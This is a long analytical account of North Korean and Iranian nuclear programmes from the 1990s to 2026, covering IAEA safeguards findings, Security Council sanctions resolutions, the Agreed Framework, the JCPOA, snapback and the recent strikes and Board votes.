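Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* gives a higher estimate of 1,700 to 2,400 kg by 2007, enough for 350 to 500 weapons. It assumes that all three reactors would have made weapons-grade plutonium, whereas Albright expected the largest to run mainly for electricity. North Korea never finished either of the larger reactors, even after the freeze ended, though eight years of neglect may be the reason. The 40 kg estimate is the safest because it relies only on the smallest reactor, which already worked. That would have been enough for eight weapons at about 5 kg each.

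The Framework broke down over uranium enrichment. By 2002 American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was secretly buying equipment for centrifuges, and in October an American envoy, James Kelly, raised this in Pyongyang. He reported that officials had admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The Framework's freeze covered the graphite reactors and related plants and did not mention enrichment, but North Korea had also promised to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

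Relations were already poor. The consortium had poured the first concrete for the new reactors only that August, and in November it stopped the fuel oil deliveries. North Korea removed the seals and cameras in December, and the inspectors left on the 31st.

Critics had objected from the start that North Korea was getting modern reactors and oil for stopping something it should never have done, and that other governments would learn from this. The discovery of the enrichment effort then seemed to them to prove that North Korea had taken the benefits while pursuing a bomb by another route.

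Lewis argues the opposite. If the North Korean records are accurate, the country did not have enough separated plutonium for a bomb in 2002, and the decision to let the Framework collapse was "a fateful error" that allowed it to go from no weapons to many. A commenter on his post replied that North Korea had chosen to build weapons and had only ever paused the work.

On plutonium, the record supports the deal's defenders. The reactor stood idle for eight years, the IAEA monitored the fuel rods from 1994, and the enrichment effort of 2002 was still years from producing a bomb. The deal's worst weakness was that the rods stayed in North Korea. The Framework provided for their removal only at a later stage, which the parties never reached. Between January and June 2003, after the inspectors had gone, North Korea reprocessed the rods and recovered an estimated 20 to 28 kg of plutonium, which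 provided much of the material for its first weapons.

### Leaving the treaty

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and describe the events, but no one else has to agree with its reasons.

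North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty has no procedure for pausing a notice, so many governments thought the notice period had to start again, which would have kept North Korea bound until 10 April 2003. The parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At later NPT meetings, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight so that nobody had to decide.

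The three months are supposed to give the Council time to act. The Board found a further breach and reported it on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed the matter on 9 April, but China opposed any pressure and the Council did not even issue a statement. It adopted no resolution on North Korea until July 2006, after a series of missile tests.

Withdrawal also ends a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspections with it. Goldschmidt's proposal would have the Council require a departing state to surrender its material and equipment. Some experts also want a state found in noncompliance to have to sign a back-up agreement covering all its plants, which would take effect if the state left the treaty. It would be of the older, item-specific type, which has no link to the treaty. North Korea already had an item-specific agreement from 1977, but it covered only the Soviet-supplied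 research reactor and a small test assembly.

A back-up agreement would remove the legal excuse for expelling inspectors and give the Council a clear breach to respond to. It would not have got inspectors into the waste sites in 1993, when North Korea was fully bound by its existing safeguards agreement and refused anyway. A duty to return foreign equipment would also have taken little from North Korea, since it had built the 5-megawatt reactor itself.

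### Six tests and a wall of sanctions

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The yield was under 1 kiloton, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a small fraction of the Nagasaki bomb's. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. It ordered North Korea to stop testing, give up its nuclear and missile programmes and return to the NPT. Further sanctions followed each of the five later tests:

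| Event | Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| First test, October 2006 | 1718 | Ban on trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; no luxury goods |
| Second test, May 2009 | 1874 | Ban on nearly all arms exports; cargo searches; a panel of experts |
| Third test, February 2013 | 2094 | Limits on banking and bulk cash |
| Fourth test, January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
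| Fifth test, September 2016 | 2321 | A fixed cap on coal exports |
| Sixth test, September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined fuel imports |
| Long-range missile, November 2017 | 2397 | Refined fuel cut to 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home |

Inspectors returned temporarily between the first two tests. In February 2007 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut down its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil, and the IAEA monitored the shutdown from July. The talks stalled in late 2008 over how to verify North Korea's new declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples, the method that had exposed its earlier declaration as false. In April 2009 the Council condemned a rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, who have not returned since.

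The early resolutions mainly targeted weapons and the people who made them. The Council did not target the wider economy until 2016, ten years after the first test. By then North Korea already had a working design. The later measures did hurt North Korea. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle plants at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump refused, partly because North Korea had enrichment plants elsewhere. So sanctions gave the United States something to bargain with, but they did not stop the programme. This fits Miller's finding that sanctions seldom work on isolated governments that have already accepted the consequences of building a bomb.

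Agreement in the Council has since broken down. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a new set of sanctions, the first such veto since the Council began imposing sanctions on North Korea in 2006. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen members voted for the extension, and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions were out of date and had wanted them to expire unless the Council renewed them. Western governments pointed out that Russia was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for, and that the panel was investigating the purchases.

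In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military trade with Russia. No permanent member can veto the team, and it can publish without Russian or Chinese consent. But it has no UN mandate, so governments have no duty to answer its questions, and those that distrust its members can dismiss its reports as one-sided. The panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings slower and more cautious but harder to reject.

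### Watching from orbit

The IAEA now monitors North Korea through satellite images and published material. In its 2022 report, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency said that without access it "cannot confirm either the operational status or the configuration/design features" of the plants. It can still infer some activity, because a steam plant gives off smoke when the reprocessing plant is working. From such evidence, the agency judged that North Korea had separated plutonium between January and September 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025).

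Enrichment is harder to see. The agency's report of August 2026, as described in Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*, identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. Analysts identified the plant by matching satellite images of the building under construction with interior photographs of Kim's visit in June, which North Korea had chosen to publish through state media. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun enriching uranium in January.

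In November Grossi told the Board that workers had finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

VERTIC, a verification research group in London, estimated in June 2026 that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). That is about 13 significant quantities a year, whereas the old reactor makes less than one significant quantity of plutonium a year. The estimate is of capacity, not output, and rests on assumptions about centrifuges that no outsider has been able to examine. If it is roughly right, uranium now matters far more to the arsenal than the plutonium that the IAEA questioned in 1992 and the Agreed Framework froze.

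Grossi said in April 2026 that North Korea had "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. North Korea's mission in Vienna has said that the agency has "no legal right" to interfere with a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. At the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, a record number of countries backed a joint statement on the North Korean programme, according to Ambassador Kaifu Atsushi's statement to the IAEA Board of Governors (Kaifu, 2026). The joint statement was not binding, and North Korea had finished the new Yongbyon plant by early June.

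## Iran from 2002 to 2018: referral, sanctions and the nuclear deal

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be for enriching uranium. Arak was for making heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the dispute that followed. Inspectors kept measuring its declared uranium as Iran expanded enrichment despite Security Council orders to stop.

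### What inspectors found

In September 2002 ElBaradei, then Director General, asked to see the sites. Iran agreed to a visit in October but put it off until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant with over 100 of its planned 1,000 or so centrifuges in place, and a larger one being built to hold more than 50,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board of Governors that June.

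The agency did not count the secret construction as a breach, because the old 180-day rule for announcing new plants still applied to Iran and safeguards do not cover heavy-water plants.

The breaches concerned 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds that Iran had imported from China in 1991 and never reported. Iran said the amount was too small to report, but the agency pointed out that the threshold Iran cited applied only to advance notice.

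Inspectors then found that one of the imported cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials first blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg, but in October 2003 they admitted that engineers had used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran had hidden other experiments by declaring the uranium used in them as lost in processing. Some of this "lost" uranium had gone into a research reactor, and chemists had later separated a little plutonium from it.

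Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye until August 2003. The samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran attributed to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. It had bought parts through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and later analysis mostly supported its explanation.

The IAEA's November 2003 report described 18 years of undeclared centrifuge work and 12 years of laser enrichment experiments. Iran had continued its policy of concealment until that October. The report called Iran's failures to declare its nuclear work "breaches", but said there was no evidence so far that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme.

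### Forty-two months to a report

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, 42 months after the announcement about Natanz. Inspectors spent the first 15 months, up to the November 2003 report, establishing the facts, largely because Iran kept changing its story. The Board took another 22 months to find Iran in noncompliance and five more to report it to the Security Council, so governments took 27 months to act on facts they already had.

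ElBaradei's use of the word "breaches", which his lawyers had told him he could choose, made it easier for the Board to wait. The Board waited mainly because Britain, France and Germany had struck a deal with Iran in Tehran on 21 October 2003. Iran promised to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol before ratifying it. The United States was pressing for a report to the Security Council, but the Board welcomed the deal and made no finding of noncompliance (IAEA, 2003).

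Iran and the three European governments renewed the suspension in November 2004. They could not agree on what should follow, because the Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently. In August 2005 Iran restarted the plant at Esfahan that makes uranium hexafluoride. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China were among the 12 members that abstained. The IAEA's resolution GOV/2005/77 (2005) based the finding on breaches detailed in the November 2003 report, so the Board could have made the finding two years earlier.

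The resolution deferred the decision on when to report Iran to the Council. A U.S. government statement explained that the Board was giving Iran another chance to choose diplomacy. Jenkins, the former British ambassador, wrote for the Arms Control Association that ElBaradei had openly opposed the finding. Jenkins thought there would most likely have been no finding if the decision had been ElBaradei's alone.

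In January 2006 Iran broke the seals on its centrifuge sites and resumed research. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council; Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) shows that Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September, voted in favour. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia and China had agreed to the report on condition that the Council not act until after the Board's March meeting.

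The day after the vote, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Within a week it was enriching uranium in a single centrifuge at Natanz.

The delay brought about two years in which Iran enriched no uranium at Natanz and inspectors had wider access than its safeguards agreement gave them. But Iran kept its trained engineers and its equipment, and it had begun to abandon the suspension before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. An earlier report might have ended the suspension sooner, and nobody can show that it would have led to a better suspension.

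### What the Council demanded and what Iran built

The Board had called the suspension voluntary and "non legally binding". In July 2006 the UN Security Council made it compulsory with *Resolution 1696*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council did not claim that Iran had to give up enrichment permanently. Russia's ambassador called the demand an "interim measure" until negotiators settled the issue, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the UN Security Council Resolutions Say (and Don't Say)*.

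The votes and main additions below come from the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | One month to suspend enrichment and reprocessing; no sanctions yet |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; order to suspend heavy-water projects |
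| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on buying Iranian arms; 28 more people and organisations under asset freezes |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | First travel bans; call to inspect suspect cargo |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Nothing new |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Embargo on heavy weapons; ban on ballistic missile activity; panel of experts |

Iran finished its first cascade of 164 centrifuges in March 2006. By November 2007 it was running 18 cascades of that size, or 2,952 machines, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2009) put the number of machines enriching uranium at 4,920 and the total output of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at 1,339 kg. By May 2010, a month before Resolution 1929, output had reached 2,427 kg (IAEA, 2010).

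Growth then slowed for a time. ISIS's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, from Albright's research institute, recorded a fall to 3,772 working machines in January 2010. Around then, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges damaged by the Stuxnet computer worm. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* reports that some American officials thought the worm had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, while others pointed to how quickly Iran recovered. Iran Watch counted more than 18,000 installed centrifuges by November 2013.

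The Council had also asked the IAEA to report on whether Iran was obeying the order to suspend. Findlay calls this reporting pointless, since Iran had said from the start that it would never accept the demand. The inspectors could count the new centrifuges precisely, but this gave the Council no new way to stop Iran from installing them.

### A second hidden plant

In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days before. Iran claimed that the old 180-day rule still applied, which the agency disputed.

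France's ambassador told the Council that Fordow, which had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, was "far too small for civilian purposes" (UN, 2010). If each machine does about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, a typical estimate for Iran's first model, the IR-1, the plant could do 2,700 SWU a year. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes more than 100,000 SWU, so Fordow would need about 40 years to do it. But it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in under nine months if it started from reactor-grade uranium.

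In February 2010 Iran also began enriching to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Brazil and Turkey persuaded it that May to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride to Turkey in return for reactor fuel. That amount was about two-thirds of what Iran had produced when the big powers first proposed such a swap in the autumn of 2009, but only half of what it had produced by May 2010. The agreement also did not stop Iran enriching. Three weeks later the Council adopted Resolution 1929, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. Crail noted that no member had voted against sanctions on Iran before.

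### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran agreed in November 2013 to an interim freeze with the five permanent members of the Council and Germany. The full deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. It gave up the demand for suspension and set numerical limits in exchange for lifting sanctions:

| | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | More than 18,000 installed | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
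| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent until the interim freeze | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Low-enriched hexafluoride | Several tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | Enriching to 20 per cent until the interim freeze | No uranium on site | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Under construction | Core filled with concrete; new design making much less plutonium | Permanent |

The negotiators chose these limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,360 SWU when starting from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride contains 203 kg of uranium, and using it first would save roughly 950 SWU. The remaining work, roughly 4,400 SWU, would take 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges nearly a year. In 2013, with tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 9,000 centrifuges running, Iran could have produced the same amount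 of weapons-grade uranium in under three months.

These limits changed what inspectors had to detect. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state may enrich uranium with any number of centrifuges if it declares them, but the deal made it a violation for Iran to use more than 5,060, which inspectors could establish by counting.

### Continuous monitoring and a 24-day clock

Iran again agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the deal added checks that no other country had accepted. Instruments at Natanz measured the enrichment level continuously, and inspectors could visit every day. The deal also allowed the agency to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. Iran would therefore have needed secret sources of centrifuges and uranium to run a secret enrichment plant.

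The deal set a timetable for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the IAEA asked to visit one and Iran refused, the two had 14 days from the request to find a solution. A commission of the deal's eight parties then had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five votes, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China.

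Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to empty a building. The Kalaye case suggests that this would not hide work with uranium. Iran had kept samplers out for months and renovated the workshop, but the swabs still picked up enriched particles. The objection is much stronger for computer modelling or tests with ordinary explosives, which may leave no nuclear traces. Even so, the 24-day process was much faster than arbitration over a special inspection.

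### How snapback reversed the veto

Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, endorsed the deal and provided for the end of the earlier UN sanctions. Iran's opponents feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The resolution dealt with this through a procedure known as snapback:

1. A government in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
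2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would *keep* the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return.

The Security Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions would return if no resolution passed. A single veto could therefore restore them, and Russia and China could not prevent this. A government could notify the Council without a finding from the IAEA's Board, although the deal expected the parties to spend about five weeks trying to settle the dispute first.

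Snapback was a poor response to a small violation because it restored all six earlier resolutions at once. Iran had declared in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany used it less than two months before that date.

### Did sanctions or concessions produce the deal?

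Supporters of pressure point to the timing as evidence that it worked. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted, and Iran accepted the interim freeze five months later.

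The opposing case is that the talks succeeded because the United States stopped insisting on zero enrichment, a change it signalled in secret meetings with Iran in Oman. While sanctions tightened, Iran's centrifuge count rose from 164 to more than 18,000. Iran had already been willing to accept limits in March 2005, when it offered the Europeans a plan that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, fewer than the deal allowed ten years later.

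The 2005 offer is strong evidence that sanctions were not needed to make Iran consider a cap. But the offer was vaguer than the deal and contained nothing like its monitoring, and Iran accepted far more once it had oil revenue to regain. Concessions probably made an agreement possible, and sanctions improved its terms. American and European sanctions hurt Iran most. The Council's resolutions helped mainly by making it easier for other governments and banks to go along with those sanctions.

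### Closing the weapons file

Before sanctions could end, the IAEA had to finish its inquiry into whether Iran had worked on a bomb. On 2 December 2015, Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. The agency had no credible sign of such activities after 2009.

The report also said that the agency could not verify what had happened at Parchin, a military base where it suspected high-explosive tests, and that some of Iran's explanations were implausible. The Board nonetheless closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December. Findlay observed that the agency was checking whether both sides had completed a list of agreed steps on time, and they had. The steps required Iran to give answers, but Iran could get sanctions relief even if those answers were incomplete.

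The United States had made the same choice with North Korea in 1994, limiting future production and postponing questions about past nuclear work. The choice is defensible, since a dispute over old experiments could have wrecked a deal that removed most of Iran's enriched uranium. But inspectors who do not know what a state once built cannot be sure what equipment or material it still has, and questions about undeclared sites came back after 2018.

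### Compliance and the American exit

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended. By then Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia. Over the next two years, Amano regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran exceeded its 130-tonne allowance of heavy water twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and sent the excess abroad.

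President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles and that it had freed money for Iran's allies in the region. A week earlier Israel had published documents from a secret Iranian archive on past weapons work. They strengthened the suspicion that Iran had lied to the agency before 2015, but did not show it was breaking the deal's limits in 2018. On 9 May Amano said Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

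The US withdrawal also left the remaining Western parties with four votes in the commission, one short of the five needed to order Iran to open a site.

By November 2018 the United States had restored its own sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments stayed in the deal, but most large European companies left Iran to keep their access to the American market. Snapback protected the other parties against Iranian violations, but Iran had no equivalent way to restore the trade it had been promised. Its main remedy under the deal was to stop observing its own limits.

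## Iran from 2019 to 2026: lost access, military strikes and a blocked Security Council

Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for a year after the United States left it in May 2018. In May 2019, having gained little of the trade it expected from the deal, Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in stages. By July it had exceeded both the 300 kg limit on its low-enriched uranium and the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment, and in November it began enriching at Fordow again. The IAEA could report each step quickly because the deal's monitoring was still in place. By 2026, its inspectors were still working at only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power station.

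### Enrichment grew as monitoring shrank

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's past nuclear weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came soon. Iran reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz.

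On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the rule that requires early notice of new plants. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear facilities, but not the workshops that made centrifuges. The agency's cameras continued recording there at first, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 the Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors who, according to Grossi, made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country.

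Inspectors could still follow the declared uranium closely. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Their swabs contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation, and inspectors found no stock of uranium enriched to that level.

The IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built. In his 4 June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Grossi wrote that the agency could say nothing about the current number because it had not seen the workshops since February 2021. Iran could have installed uncounted machines at a site the agency did not know about.

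Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from 55.6 kg in August 2022 to 164.7 kg two years later, according to the agency's quarterly estimates. It rose from 274.8 kg in February 2025 to 408.6 kg in mid-May, an increase large enough for three bombs. No other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level. The enrichment did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement because Iran had declared it.

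### Old uranium at undeclared sites

Iran's breach concerned smaller amounts and much older work. Documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive in 2018 pointed to several places where Iran might have handled undeclared uranium. In February 2019, inspectors took samples at one of them, a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for much of 2020, and samples later taken at both also contained uranium.

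Grossi set out the agency's conclusions on 31 May 2025 in a report known as GOV/2025/25. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places:

- **Lavisan-Shian.** Iranian scientists used uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources for explosive tests. A neutron source starts the chain reaction in a bomb.
- **Varamin.** A pilot plant processed uranium ore and converted it into other compounds between 1999 and 2003.
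- **Turquzabad.** From 2009 to 2018 Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there.

The agency judged that these sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It had no credible sign that such a programme was still running, but it could not account for all the uranium. Iran had suggested that saboteurs might have planted the traces, and it disputed the report in a note the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

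In early June 2025 the agency knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium. It later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the war. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg based partly on the plants' past operating records.

### The finding and the first strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance, citing Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board thus applied the legal tests in both the IAEA's Statute and the safeguards agreement.

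Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

The Board's vote probably did not cause Israel's attack, because an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, but it did give Israel a convenient justification.

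The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi answered that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged facilities occasionally, but not into the bombed ones.

### An access agreement and the return of sanctions

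Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, and Iran agreed to report on the damaged ones and the uranium in them.

The agreement came twelve days after Britain, France and Germany had started snapback, the procedure in Resolution 2231 that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The three countries had offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A second attempt, which Russia and China backed, failed a week later by 4 votes to 9 with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive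 Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

Russia and China say that snapback never took effect. Before the vote on 19 September, Russia told the Council there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use it and called the three European governments "chronic violators" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Iran adds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and lost all legal effect (Global Issues, *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place*, 2025).

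The sanctions were due back three weeks before the expiry date, so that date helps Iran only if snapback had already failed. Russia has a stronger argument about the Europeans' own record, because in October 2023 they kept sanctions they had promised to lift. But Resolution 2231 let any government in the deal start snapback, without setting any condition on that government's own conduct. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Council rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal, whereas the three European governments had stayed in it.

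Snapback may have ended the agency's best chance of regaining access. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void after the sanctions returned, and by mid-November it had done nothing to implement the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. However, the Europeans could not have waited long to see whether Iran would honour the agreement, because their right to use snapback expired in October.

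### A second war

In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to check the tunnels, but Iran refused, saying the site had come under illegal attack.

Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva that month, the second on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to the agency's June report, the new strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Another strike hit a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The agency again stopped its inspections and returned only to Bushehr, on 1–3 June.

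Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. It provided for a final agreement that would decide what happens to the enriched uranium, for instance diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The June 2025 strikes had not affected the Tehran research reactor or a nearby laboratory. The agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at both sites but did not get in. These details come from Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of Grossi's November report.

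### Fifteen months from finding to report

The Board held four votes on Iran between June 2025 and September 2026:

| Date | For–against–abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in noncompliance but put off the report to the Security Council |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Asked for quarterly reports, including on Iran's compliance with the restored Council resolutions |
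| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Called on Iran to declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Council |

The finding of noncompliance dates from June 2025, as Reuters reports. The June 2026 resolution, which the IAEA released on the day of the vote, "recalls" a text of 12 June 2025 "which found" the noncompliance. An October 2026 article by the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

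Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that Iran had been in noncompliance, saying the supposed violations resulted from the attacks (IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). That cannot be true of the original finding, which the Board made the day before the first attack and based on undeclared uranium. His argument is stronger against the complaints the Board added in 2026, which partly concern plants that Israel and the United States had bombed.

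The Board postponed its report at five meetings. When the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the September resolution, they said each delay had given Iran time to change course but none had improved its cooperation (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). This is accurate, but two wars took place in the same fifteen months, so the period is a poor test of whether giving Iran more time improves its cooperation.

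Iran had responded to earlier votes by cutting inspectors' access or expanding its nuclear programme. By the September vote, it had little access left to withdraw. It threatened to retaliate before the vote took place, but its mission's first reaction afterwards did not mention retaliation, Reuters reported.

The September resolution (GOV/2026/61) asked Grossi to send itself, the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It imposed no sanctions and endorsed a diplomatic settlement.

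### What Russia and China could still block

Snapback had bypassed the Russian and Chinese vetoes over the old sanctions, but not their power over the bodies that supervise those sanctions.

The day after the Board's vote, a push began to revive the Security Council's sanctions committee on Iran. Russia and China opposed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The UN Secretariat had already restored the committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and companies. But sanctions committees work by consensus, so a committee can do little when two members say it does not legally exist.

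On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American-backed resolution on a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly now meets after every veto but cannot overturn one.

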